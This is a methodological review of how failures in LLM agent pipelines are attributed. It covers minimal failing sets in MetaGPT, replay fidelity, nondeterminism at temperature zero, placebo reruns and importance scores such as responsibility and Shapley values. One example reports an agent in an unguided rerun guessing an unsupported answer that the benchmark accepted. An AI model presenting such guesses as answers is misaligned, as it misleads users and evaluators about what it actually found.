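Lyu and colleagues applied the search to MetaGPT. They used the same model in every module, either GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 or Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B, always at temperature zero. The problems came from four benchmarks. HumanEval-ET and MBPP-ET contain basic programming tasks, CodeContest contains competition problems, and CoderEval is drawn from real projects on GitHub. Each of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark used about 25 million tokens and took 8 to 12 hours.

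For each setting, CAM combined the minimal failing sets into a ranking of the 12 features, using an importance score that gives a feature more weight when the sets containing it are small. To check the rankings, two programmers with at least five years of experience examined a random 15% of the problems in each setting. They saw the task, the intermediate outputs and the final code, but not CAM's results, and ranked the features they considered responsible for failure.

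CAM's rankings agreed closely with the programmers', with a Kendall's τ between 0.76 and 0.91. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Twelve features make 66 pairs, so if there were no ties, CAM and the programmers disagreed on three pairs in the best setting and eight in the worst.

This check is limited, though, because the programmers judged by reading the outputs, which can't establish what caused a failure. They were also looking for what made runs fail, while CAM is meant to find what successful runs depend on. Some agreement would be likely anyway, since an experienced programmer would expect a wrong problem statement to do more harm than a wrong list of files. The comparison also covers overall rankings, not individual combinations. CAM could miss many pairs and still rank the features in much the same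 order, because single features make up most of the score.

Single features contributed 81.6% of the total score, pairs 15.9%, and sets of three, four and five features 1.5%, 0.7% and 0.2%. Because a set of n features adds only 1/n to the total score, these percentages understate how common the larger sets were. Undoing this weighting suggests that roughly two thirds of the sets had one member, a quarter had two, and about 7% had three or more.

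Part of this decline comes from the search, which may try only ten of several hundred larger combinations. But ordinary software shows a similar pattern. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system and compared them with earlier studies. Most failures required only one or two conditions, and none required more than six. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this pattern the interaction rule in its guide *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* (updated 2024).

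The comparison supports limiting set size, but only by analogy. Kuhn and colleagues counted the input conditions that trigger an existing fault, whereas CAM counts how many errors a pipeline can tolerate before it fails. A pipeline that states the same information in six places might still succeed with errors in five of them and fail only when the sixth is also wrong.

### Features that matter in combination

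The results for individual features show how much a search limited to single changes would miss. For each feature, the table gives the number of settings in which it was among the five most important and groups the minimal failing sets that contain it by size.

| Feature | Settings in top five (of 12) | Fails alone | In a pair | In a set of three to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | 12 | 97.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
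| Data structures | 12 | 53.9% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| Implementation approach | 10 | 65.7% | 15.7% | 18.7% |
| Language of the documentation | 10 | 25.1% | 63.2% | 11.6% |
| Programming language | 8 | 21.2% | 45.6% | 33.3% |
| Analysis of the requirements | 3 | 34.0% | 40.8% | 25.3% |
| Comparison with similar problems | 3 | 28.2% | 43.7% | 28.0% |
| Required packages | 2 | 46.2% | 46.2% | 7.6% |
| Pool of requirements | 0 | 63.6% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
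| Breakdown of the requirements' logic | 0 | 74.3% | 18.6% | 7.1% |
| List of output files | 0 | 55.9% | 37.3% | 6.7% |
| Knowledge shared between modules | 0 | 65.6% | 27.3% | 7.1% |

The problem statement behaves almost exactly like R. When it appears in a minimal failing set, it is nearly always the only member. The programming language is at the other extreme, since 78.8% of its sets include other members, yet it was among the top five in eight settings. The natural language of the documentation ranked even higher, though it mostly appeared in pairs.

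How often a feature fails alone doesn't determine how important it is. The breakdown of the requirements' logic was the only member in 74.3% of the sets that contained it, but it never ranked in the top five, so only a few of all the sets can have contained it. Developers deciding where to add checks need both the ranking, which measures how much a feature matters, and the set sizes, which show whether they can check it by itself.

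The results of Lyu and colleagues fit redundancy at least as well as their own explanation, which is that some failures come from subtle incompatibilities between features that each seem correct. They recommend checking features against one another, but if {L, D} is a minimal failing set, the run with only L corrupted must have passed even though its plan contradicts itself. The run fails when both features are wrong, even though they may then be compatible with each other, as Java and a HashMap are.

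A consistency check would flag the plan with the Python dict, which works, and approve the plan with the HashMap, which doesn't. It could still be useful as an early warning, because one more error would make the contradictory plan fail. But to catch the plan that is consistently wrong, the check would have to compare it with the user's original request.

### How the rankings change with the model and the task

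With GPT-4o-mini, the problem statement consistently ranked first. With the other two models, both trained mainly on code, the data structures ranked above it on CoderEval and came close to it on the other benchmarks. Lyu and colleagues suggest that models trained on code write better designs and so benefit more from them, an idea they later tested by mixing models in one pipeline. The rankings don't establish this explanation, because the same model wrote the designs and turned them into code. The data structures might matter more because these models write them well, or because they follow them more closely when coding. The analysis also included only solved problems, which differed between models.

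Importance seemed to be more evenly spread on harder tasks. Lyu and colleagues measured this by the standard deviation of the importance scores, which is low when the scores are close together. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 0.177 on CodeContest, compared with 0.214 on HumanEval-ET and 0.224 on MBPP-ET. The other two models also had their lowest values on CodeContest, 0.114 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and 0.132 for Qwen. The researchers attribute this to hard problems requiring the pipeline to combine information from many features, while easy ones need only a few.

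The standard deviation also falls if all the scores shrink in proportion, so a lower standard deviation doesn't by itself show that importance is more evenly shared. The pipeline solved only about 10% of the CodeContest problems, compared with at least 60% on the two easy benchmarks, so the CodeContest ranking is based only on the small minority of hard problems that these models could solve.

The ranking also depended on the type of task. On CoderEval, where programs often rely on external libraries, the features concerning packages, files and shared information ranked above the analysis features and about as high as the specification. This is plausible, since a wrong package name can stop such a program from running. A developer whose pipeline works on real software projects would therefore be unwise to rely on a ranking from short, self-contained exercises.

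The broad pattern carried over to another pipeline, Self-Collaboration, where the problem statement again had the highest score. But the breakdown of the requirements' logic, which never reached the top five in MetaGPT, was more important in Self-Collaboration.

Lyu and colleagues also repeated the MetaGPT analysis with DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before each answer. The specification and design features again ranked highest on all four benchmarks, and the scores were again closest together on CodeContest, with a standard deviation of 0.138. The result shows that a reasoning model can depend on the same fields. It doesn't show how the model's reasoning uses them, because the analysis covered only the outputs that R1 passed to later modules.

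All four models are old by the field's standards. The three main ones came out in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, while the paper appeared in October 2026. The closest evidence from a somewhat newer model is in *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026), although Liu switched five components on and off instead of corrupting their outputs. The components were planning instructions, tool access, a memory, instructions to reason step by step, and prompts for the agent to review its own work. They have only 32 combinations, including the one with no components, so Liu could test them all without rules for skipping any.

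With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the separate effects of the components explained 91.6% of the variation in scores on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several facts. Tools may account for much of this, because agents without them also lacked the instructions for submitting an answer. Some effects reversed depending on which other components were present. Adding reasoning instructions to an agent that had only tools lowered its score by 0.07, but adding them to one with planning, tools and review raised it by 0.09.

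Liu concludes that developers can't reliably find the best combination by adding one component at a time, but the results for the main example, a benchmark of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, don't support this. According to Liu, such a search would stop at tools alone, with an accuracy of 0.22, and miss the best combination (tools, reasoning and review), which reached 0.43. But tools and review together reached 0.33 in Liu's results, so a search that always added the most helpful component would add review to tools, then add the reasoning instructions and reach 0.43. The reversals on HotpotQA are better evidence that a component's effect depends on what else is present.

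These interactions seemed to disappear with the newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Liu tested eight of the combinations with it on 100 HotpotQA questions, and all scored between 0.395 and 0.398. If this holds for more capable models in general, developers may have less reason to worry about which components they combine.

Combinations of errors may still matter, because an agent that can manage without planning instructions may still follow a wrong plan when it receives one. In the running example, a stronger coder might work out from the style of the request that the user wants Python, even if L and D are both wrong, and {L, D} would no longer be a failing set. Or it might follow instructions more strictly and write Java whenever L specifies it, in which case an error in L alone would make the pipeline fail. Researchers would have to repeat the corruption experiments with current models to find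 out which happens.

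## Rerunning the pipeline and ruling out chance

CAM's search counts a feature as decisive if one run fails after that feature is corrupted. That conclusion holds only if everything before the corrupted feature was the same as in the original run, and if the run wouldn't have failed anyway. In the running example, a researcher can meet the first condition by handing the coder the changed plan. The first condition is harder to meet in a pipeline that uses tools, and the second is a problem for nearly every pipeline that calls an LLM.

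### What a rerun has to hold fixed

The simplest rerun starts the whole pipeline again from the user's request. But then the planner writes a new plan, and if the run passes, nobody can tell whether the intended correction or the new plan was responsible. A rerun that isolates one change has to keep the following as they were:

- the request, the pipeline's code, the model version and its settings
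- every output that modules wrote before the point of change
- the results that tools returned, and the state of the files, databases and accounts that those tools had altered
- the position in any sequence of random numbers that the pipeline or its tools draw on
- the order in which modules acted, if several worked at the same time

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this called SymTrace. During the original run, it records every request to a model or tool, along with the reply. During the rerun, it checks each request before the chosen step against the recording. If the request matches, SymTrace returns the recorded reply, and at the first mismatch it stops. At the chosen step it adds the correction, and from there on the models and tools respond live.

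Replaying a tool's recorded reply doesn't repeat the changes the tool made. If a tool created an order in a shop's database and replied "success", SymTrace can replay that reply, but the order won't exist unless someone also resets the database and creates it again. Without the order, later steps that look it up will fail for a reason unrelated to the correction. Luan and colleagues state that the tool's effects must be restored, but they didn't exclude runs where this might not have happened. Services outside the researcher's control can also change between runs. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but refused the same kind of request in the rerun because there had been too many requests.

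### Why temperature zero isn't enough

A hosted model often gives different text for the same input, even at temperature zero, where it picks its top-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this mainly to how servers group requests. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The programs that do the arithmetic add numbers in an order that suits the batch size. Because computers round numbers as they add them, a different order can give a slightly different sum. Other people's requests can therefore shift a model's scores slightly, and when two tokens are almost tied, the shift can make the model pick the other one. All the text after that token may then be different.

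The lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". After the lab replaced the arithmetic programs with versions that perform operations in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

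This fix slows the server. In the lab's own test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a server's output fell 56% when only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, and suggests that this is why providers seldom offer the option. *CoRun* (2026) describes a faster method that produces 15 to 324% more output than the batch-invariant approach, but a developer who rents a model can't install it.

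Like batching, prefix caching can cause identical requests to get different answers. A server that uses it stores its calculations for the beginning of a text and reuses them when another request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this effect in experiments that sent every request alone, so batch size couldn't vary. Caching matters for attribution because reruns from the middle of a trace repeatedly send the same long beginning. The server may have calculated that beginning from scratch in the original run but read it from the cache in the reruns.

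A fixed random seed doesn't solve the problem either, because it controls the random choice between tokens but not these numerical differences (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), researchers sent a hosted model the same request for a program 50 times with the same seed. The first three programs all differed, and 18 of the 50 were fully correct. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated four calls to a hosted model with a fixed seed, and none returned the same text again. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls did. Some services have also withdrawn the temperature setting. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it.

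Average scores can look stable despite this. *MemCode* (2026), which presents a memory system for agents, reports six runs of one pipeline at temperature zero, in which the number of correct answers varied only between 1,199 and 1,212 out of 1,540. But the third run got more questions right overall than the second and fewer of those that require combining several facts, so some answers must have changed from right to wrong while others changed from wrong to right. Attribution depends on individual answers, so a stable average gives little assurance that it is reliable.

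Shah therefore treats the model call as the one part of a run that researchers can't make repeatable. His software reports how often a replayed call produces the same action as before. He also observed that a local model replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

### Checking that the restored run is the same run

Researchers can also restart from a snapshot, a saved copy of the environment at some step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how well this works on AgentCE-Bench, a set of tasks in which tools can fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed script that retried each failed call, so that the model couldn't cause any differences. They saved snapshots at 24 points in these tasks and verified each restored copy with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the saved data changes.

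In the main version of the experiment, they restored each snapshot five times and started every copy with the same random seed as the original run. The five copies agreed with one another at all 24 points. But they differed from the original run's continuation at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The cause was the random-number generator. A seed fixes the sequence of numbers, but the original run had already used some of them before the snapshot. The copies restarted the sequence from the beginning, so they all had the same tool failures, which differed from those in the original run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position in the sequence, the copies matched the original run at all 24 points. Rebuilding the state by repeating all the earlier steps with the same seed also worked.

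Comparing restored copies with one another is a poor test of a snapshot, because they can share the same mistake. Shared randomness can also reduce the number of independent samples. If five reruns share one sequence of tool failures and the model behaves consistently, they're closer to one observation than to five. A researcher should restore the random sequence exactly to learn what would have happened in one particular run, but use fresh random numbers for each rerun to estimate how often such a run succeeds after a change.

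The final grade was the same in every comparison because the script retried each call until it succeeded. Someone checking only the final results would have found nothing wrong. Real agents might give up or choose another tool after a failure, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a difference would mislead someone studying them.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) studied 71 recorded failures of a real agent in AppWorld. AppWorld simulates apps such as a phone, a music service and a payment service, which agents operate by writing code. Liu and Lu reran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs without calling a model. They accepted a replay if it reproduced the printed output, the database changes, and the number of tests passed and failed.

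With the benchmark's declared settings, 42 of the 71 runs met this standard. When Liu and Lu reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 did. Most of the difference was harmless, because 25 runs had stopped replaying when a login token, the code that proves a user has logged in, had a different expiry time. When Liu and Lu let those runs continue, 24 reached the same databases and test results. Without the requirement for identical printed text, the declared settings reproduced 66 runs and the resets reproduced 70.

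Ignoring the printed text is safe only because the recorded code couldn't react to it. A live agent reads what the tools print and may act differently if that text changes.

The strict standard, which discards every run that fails to replay, would also skew the sample towards simpler failures. Under the declared settings, all 41 runs with at most one login replayed successfully, compared with 1 of the 30 runs with more logins. None of the 20 runs that used several apps replayed successfully. Liu and Lu didn't measure whether this skew changes which debugging method looks best.

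Even a replay that passes every check can differ in ways that matter later. For one run, both procedures reproduced the output, databases and test results. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out of the music service with the current login token and tried to edit a playlist with the first one. The edit worked under the declared settings but failed with the repeated resets, because the generator had produced the same token both times and logging out had cancelled it. The databases didn't record which tokens were cancelled. A correction that relied on the first token would therefore have passed in one reconstruction and failed in the other. However, Liu and Lu wrote this program to expose the difference, and a smaller test of 12 runs on another benchmark found no discrepancies. How often real corrections depend on such hidden state is unknown.

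Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard to deal with these problems. Under it, researchers who claim that an agent failed because of something in its history should restart it from a restored state with that thing removed, replaced or attributed to someone else. They should report how often restored runs match an unedited continuation of the original, set the required rate in advance, and show that their comparison can detect a difference. If exact repetition is impossible, as it often is with hosted models, they should run many continuations and compare success rates instead. They may also use a method that predicts the results of reruns, if they have validated it on cases with real reruns.

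Several methods, including DoVer and CausalFlow, already rerun agents from an intermediate step, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported this measurement. They haven't applied the full standard themselves. Their proposed experiment includes a control for corrected histories: a history of the same length with no errors and no useful content. If an agent does better with a short correct history than with a long faulty one, the improvement may come only from the shorter length.

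### How often luck changes the result

To measure how much results vary without correction, Luan and colleagues ran three agent systems on 200 web tasks each and restarted all 536 failed runs from the beginning without guidance. The model ran at temperature zero. Within three attempts, 37 of the failed runs succeeded, which is the 6.90% that Canale and Soulis cite.

Telling the system to reflect on its failed answer repaired 4.29%, and advice from a separate critic repaired 3.73%. Neither was better than trying again without advice.

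A passing run may not contain a repair. One task asked how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023. The pages the system retrieved didn't contain the weather records. In the runs with reflection or a critic, the system responded that it couldn't determine the answer. In an unguided rerun, it guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the benchmark accepted the guess.

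Successful runs changed outcome much more often when repeated. Luan and colleagues repeated each of 54 successful runs three times, and 85 of the 162 repetitions (52%) failed. If an experiment corrupted features in successful runs of a system this unstable, a harmless corruption would often appear to cause a failure. The instability arose partly because these systems succeeded on only 64 of 600 attempts, so their successes probably included many lucky ones. A pipeline that solves most of its tasks should be more stable. But even if unchanged runs failed only 5% of the time, a researcher who corrupted each of 12 irrelevant features in a separate run would have a 46% chance of wrongly blaming at least one.

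Restarting from the middle reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. With SymTrace, reruns that resumed at the faulty step without a correction reproduced the original failure 80.78% of the time, compared with 67.97% for complete restarts. The advantage was larger in runs where more steps came before the fault. In most cases SymTrace could preserve only two or three steps, so nearly all of the run still had to be repeated.

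Luan and colleagues also tested a repair method that looks for suspicious steps and adds an instruction to fix the problem there. One attempt repaired 20.15% of the failures, compared with 3.73% for one attempt at a randomly chosen step without evidence about what had gone wrong. The difference suggests that the method does more than give the pipeline another try. It doesn't show whether the improvement came from the choice of step or the instruction. The random step also usually isn't the one where the method intervened, and restarting from a different step can change the chance of success.

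### The placebo rerun

A placebo rerun avoids that last problem because it starts from the same step as the correction. Canale and Soulis built ReplayRCA around comparing the two. Their benchmark shows a model the full trace of a failed run and asks it to choose one step and one replacement action. The score for replacing the action aₜ at step t with a′ is

ρ̂(t, a′) = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

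where Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails, and j runs from 1 to k. Canale and Soulis used k = 5. The score is thus the success rate in five continuations after the changed action, minus the success rate in five continuations after the original one. They call it causal repair and report it in percentage points.

The runs use a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, send emails and adjust stock. Before changing anything, the software repeats all earlier actions and checks that every result matches the recording exactly. In one failed 44-step run, the agent was handling a customer's compensation for late deliveries, and the final email was missing or incomplete. Three of the diagnoses show why the placebo is necessary.

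| Step | Replacement action | Successes after it | Successes after the original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a different email to the customer | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The agent recovered in three of five reruns when it repeated its own action at step 42, but only once when it did so at step 43. Any harmless replacement at step 42 would therefore probably have looked like a repair some of the time.

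To exclude runs that recovered too easily, Canale and Soulis accepted a failure as a candidate only if the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task. For each candidate, they then replayed the agent's own first irreversible action five times. They kept failures that succeeded in at most one replay and successful runs that succeeded in at least four. This left 103 of the 143 candidates, including 62 failures, which recovered in 3.5% of their replays.

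That rate doesn't apply to every step. When Canale and Soulis restarted the same runs at random steps with the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The rate varies partly because a restart from an early step redraws more of the later ones. The paired placebo removed almost all of this chance success, leaving the random restarts with a score of −0.6 points. Subtracting a single recovery rate for the whole run couldn't have done the same, because that rate would have been too high for some steps and too low for others.

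Thirteen models diagnosed the 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from +40 to +63, and the lowest score was +32.3. Canale and Soulis compared all 78 pairs of models. If the models were equally good, chance would produce about four significant differences on average at the usual 5% level, so they corrected for the number of comparisons. After the correction, no pair differed significantly. The benchmark shows that these models can find useful corrections, but not which model is best at finding them.

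The diagnosis also varies between runs. When one model diagnosed the failures a second time, it chose the same step for 74% of them. Its overall score changed by only 3.5 points, but its score on a single failure changed by 21 points on average.

Scoring by reruns also removed the shortcut of always naming the last step. Canale and Soulis cite earlier research in which this answer was correct 67 to 96% of the time on some benchmarks with human labels. When they forced GPT-6.1 Sol to act at the last step, its score fell 17.1 points, from +45.2 to +28.1, because its corrections succeeded less often. The placebo can't explain the drop, since repeating the last action reproduces the failed result and always scores zero.

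Placebo reruns needn't double the total number of reruns, because one set can serve every replacement at the same step. The models' 792 valid diagnoses pointed to only 169 different steps across the failed runs. In the running example, one set would serve all the corruptions of R, L and D. But an unlucky placebo would then distort all those comparisons in the same direction.

### What five reruns can show

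Some methods accept a step as the cause if any of several attempts succeeds. CausalFlow does this with three proposed replacements, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe another method, AgentDebug, that allows up to five attempts. Suppose that a failed run recovers by luck 20% of the time and the changed step is irrelevant. The chance that all five attempts fail is 0.8⁵ = 0.33, so at least one succeeds with probability

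1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

and the method accepts the irrelevant step 67% of the time. If it works through a trace from the beginning and the first two steps are both irrelevant, it will stop at one of them in 89% of cases.

The table gives the chance of accepting an irrelevant step at this rate and at the two recovery rates in ReplayRCA, if the attempts are independent.

| Recovery by luck | Any of 3 succeeds | Any of 5 succeeds | At least 4 of 5 succeed |
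|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 10% | 16% | below 0.1% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 0.7% |
| 27.7% | 62% | 80% | 2.3% |

Requiring four successes nearly eliminates these errors, but it also rejects many real causes. If a correction raises the success rate from 20% to 60%, it will produce at least four successes in five attempts only about a third of the time.

A Wilson interval shows how much a small sample reveals about the underlying success rate. For a success rate p̂ in n reruns, it is

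(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Unlike the simplest textbook interval, it doesn't shrink to a single point when all the reruns succeed or all fail. Both Shah and Luan and colleagues use it. For five reruns it gives the following ranges.

| Successes in 5 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 43% |
| 1 | 4 to 62% |
| 4 | 38 to 96% |
| 5 | 57 to 100% |

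Five failures in five reruns are therefore compatible with a true recovery rate of 40%. The intervals for one and four successes out of five overlap, but those for zero and five don't. Two rates can still differ significantly when their intervals overlap slightly, so requiring no overlap is a strict test.

Fisher's exact test compares the two sets of reruns directly by calculating how often a split at least as uneven would arise if the change had no effect. With five reruns after the change and five placebo reruns, only three improvements are significant at the 5% level: five successes against none, five against one, and four against none. In the online shop example, the new email at step 43 is just significant (p = 0.048). The order lookup at step 34, with three successes against none, isn't significant (p = 0.17) despite its high score of +60.

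Testing all 44 steps would probably produce some striking differences by chance, so even the first result is doubtful. Step 43 is convincing because nine of the 13 models chose it and 43 of their 45 continuations succeeded.

The calibration in ReplayRCA has the same limitation. A run that really recovers 30% of the time has a 53% chance of succeeding at most once in five replays, which would make it pass as a stable failure. Because Canale and Soulis used those replays to select the runs, the 3.5% recovery rate is probably too low even for the step where they measured it.

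Five continuations per failure were enough to compare models. When Canale and Soulis recalculated the scores with only one continuation per failure, a model's score changed by 3.2 points on average. The number of failures was the limiting factor. They estimate that detecting a 10-point difference between two models takes about 84 failures, and a 5-point difference about 337.

A developer with one failed run can't average over other failures, so the extra reruns have to go to the step in question. For an 80% chance of detecting that a correction raises the success rate from 20% to 50%, the developer would need about 39 reruns with the correction and 39 placebo reruns. A practical approach is to run five of each to look for large effects, then repeat the most promising correction with new reruns. The developer should count the new reruns separately, because the first five helped select that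 correction, so their success rate is likely to be too high.

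## Turning the reruns into importance scores

The reruns produce a list of combinations, each marked as passing or failing. A developer deciding where to add checks usually wants something shorter, such as one importance score per feature. Researchers compute these scores in several ways, which can disagree even when every rerun is reliable and no combination is missing.

In the running example, the program passes if the plan is sound or if only L or only D is corrupted, and it fails for the other five combinations. Four common scores summarize these eight results as follows.

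| Score | R | L | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing the feature alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| CAM's feature responsibility | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

All four scores rank R highest, but they differ on L and D, which get zero in the top row and half of R's value in the second.

The effect of changing a feature alone is the failure rate after corrupting it minus the failure rate of the placebo rerun. Measuring this takes only one set of reruns per feature, but it doesn't reveal that L and D are redundant.

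### Actual causation and responsibility

Lawyers and philosophers have the same difficulty with the "but-for" test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, describe two fires advancing towards a house. Fire A burns the house down, but if it had not, fire B would have done so a little later. Under the test, fire A is therefore wrongly ruled out as a cause.

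Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause, the cause of one particular event, avoids this by allowing the but-for test under a contingency. One first changes some other circumstance, then checks whether the outcome depends on the candidate. If nobody had started fire B, for example, the house would have burned down only because of fire A. A further condition rules out contingencies that interfere with the process that produced the outcome, because otherwise fire B would also count as a cause.

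In a correct run of the example, the outcome to explain is that the program passes, and the possible causes are the sound features. If the researcher first corrupts D, the result depends on L, so the sound L is a cause of the success. The sound D is also a cause, because the result depends on D if the researcher first corrupts L.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this definition into a number. If N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the candidate, its degree of responsibility is

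1 / (N + 1)

and anything that isn't a cause gets 0. R needs no other changes and gets 1, while L and D each need one and get 1/2. In their own example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch before any single vote could decide the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six has a responsibility of 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the number to measure fault tolerance, because a component with a responsibility of 1 can bring down the system by itself.

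The number depends only on the size of the smallest set of changes. As *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) points out, it doesn't reflect how many such sets there are. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example in which players 1 and 3 can together bring about the outcome, and so can players 2 and 3. All three players get 1/2, although player 3 is indispensable. The running example has the same structure when all three features are wrong. The smallest corrections are then R and L, or R and D, and R gets the same score as L and D even though no repair works without correcting R.

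*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later made the definition stricter. The new version lets us hold other variables at their values from the actual run, but not change them. Because D was sound in the actual run, L alone is no longer a cause. L and D together are a cause, and each is only part of it. Lyu and colleagues quote this version in *CAM*. It suits their purpose because it makes the causes in the running example exactly the minimal failing sets, {R} and {L, D}.

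Holding variables fixed can change the result when a pipeline has a backup. Suppose a reviewer module compares the plan with the user's request and rewrites R if it is incorrect. In the actual run R is correct, so the reviewer changes nothing. If a researcher corrupts R and lets the reviewer respond, the reviewer repairs the plan and the program passes. If the researcher corrupts R but holds the reviewer's output at "no changes", the program fails, so under Halpern's definition the correct R caused the actual run's success.

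CAM lets all later modules respond, so it wouldn't count R here. This makes it the better choice for deciding where a pipeline needs more protection, because the reviewer already protects R. But it would be misleading about how this run succeeded, since the correct task statement came from the planner.

### How CAM's score differs from responsibility

Lyu and colleagues define the feature responsibility of a feature f as

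FR(f) = (1/|P|) Σₚ Σ_S (1/|S|)²

where P is the set of problems, p runs over these problems, and S runs over the minimal failing sets of problem p that contain f. With the running example as the only problem, R belongs to a set of one and gets 1, while L and D belong to a set of two and get (1/2)² = 1/4.

They describe the score as inspired by responsibility, but it is a different quantity. It sums over all the minimal sets that contain a feature, so it can exceed 1. A feature that makes a run fail by itself scores exactly 1 on that problem, since it can't belong to any larger minimal set. A feature that causes failure only when paired with any one of five others scores 5 × 1/4 = 1.25 and ranks higher. Many developers would still want to protect the first feature before the second.

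Squaring is also a choice Lyu and colleagues made, to give small sets substantially more weight. They cite a 1968 paper on estimating values between irregularly spaced data points, but that paper gives no reason to think that the importance of an error in a pipeline falls with the square of the number of errors it needs.

Counting each set as 1/|S| instead would raise the programming language's score by about 51%, the documentation language's by 43%, the implementation approach's by 10%, and the problem statement's by less than 1%, as roughly estimated from the published set sizes. Features that matter mostly in combination would move closer to the top. Lyu and colleagues don't report a ranking with any other weight, so it is unclear how many places would change.

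Averaging over problems makes the score more like what Chockler and Halpern call blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations someone considers possible. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10.

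Dubslaff and colleagues had already used the name "feature responsibility" for software with switchable options. Their version always lies between 0 and 1 and applies to one configuration. They define blame separately, as an average over configurations that can be weighted by how often users choose each one. CAM combines the two steps in one formula and gives every solved problem the same weight.

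### The Shapley value

Suppose a researcher corrupts all the features one at a time in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average increase in the failure rate when the researcher corrupts it, across all possible orders. The running example has six such orders.

| Order of corruption | Feature that makes the run fail |
|---|---|
| R, L, D | R |
| R, D, L | R |
| L, R, D | R |
| D, R, L | R |
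| L, D, R | D |
| D, L, R | L |

R therefore gets 4/6, and L and D get 1/6 each. In general, for a set N of n features,

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all combinations without feature i, and v(S) is the failure rate when the features in S are corrupt. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced this formula in 1953 to divide a joint gain among the players of a cooperative game. The values always add up to the total effect of corrupting everything, which is 1 here.

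This total depends on the weights in the formula. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compares the Shapley value with the Banzhaf index, which has the same form but weights every combination equally. In the running example, the Banzhaf index gives R 3/4 and the others 1/4 each, for a total of 5/4.

The Shapley value is also the only one of the four scores that stays the same whether a researcher corrupts features of the intact plan or corrects features of the fully corrupted one. The scores for correcting features are as follows.

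| Score for corrections | R | L | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of correcting the feature alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| CAM's formula, applied to corrections | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The Shapley values are the same for corrections and corruptions because reversing any order of corrections gives an order of corruptions in which the same feature changes the result. This makes them a convenient overall summary, but R's value of 2/3 doesn't show that corrupting R alone breaks the program while correcting R alone fixes nothing.

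Exact Shapley values for MetaGPT's 12 features would require the results of all 4,096 combinations for every problem. Sampling random orders needs fewer reruns, but each order takes 12, so CAM's budget of 100 runs would cover only eight orders. If corrupting more features never turns a failure into a pass, the minimal failing sets determine which combinations fail. A researcher who has found them all can then calculate the Shapley values without further reruns.

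The Shapley formula needs only v(S), which a researcher can measure by intervening. Lyu and colleagues don't calculate Shapley values, but they contrast them with CAM and describe them as relying mainly on observational data without a strict causal structure, which is true of some uses. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which scores how much individual database entries contribute to a query's answer, explicitly separates specifying the game, meaning what counts as success for each combination, from the later step of applying the formula.

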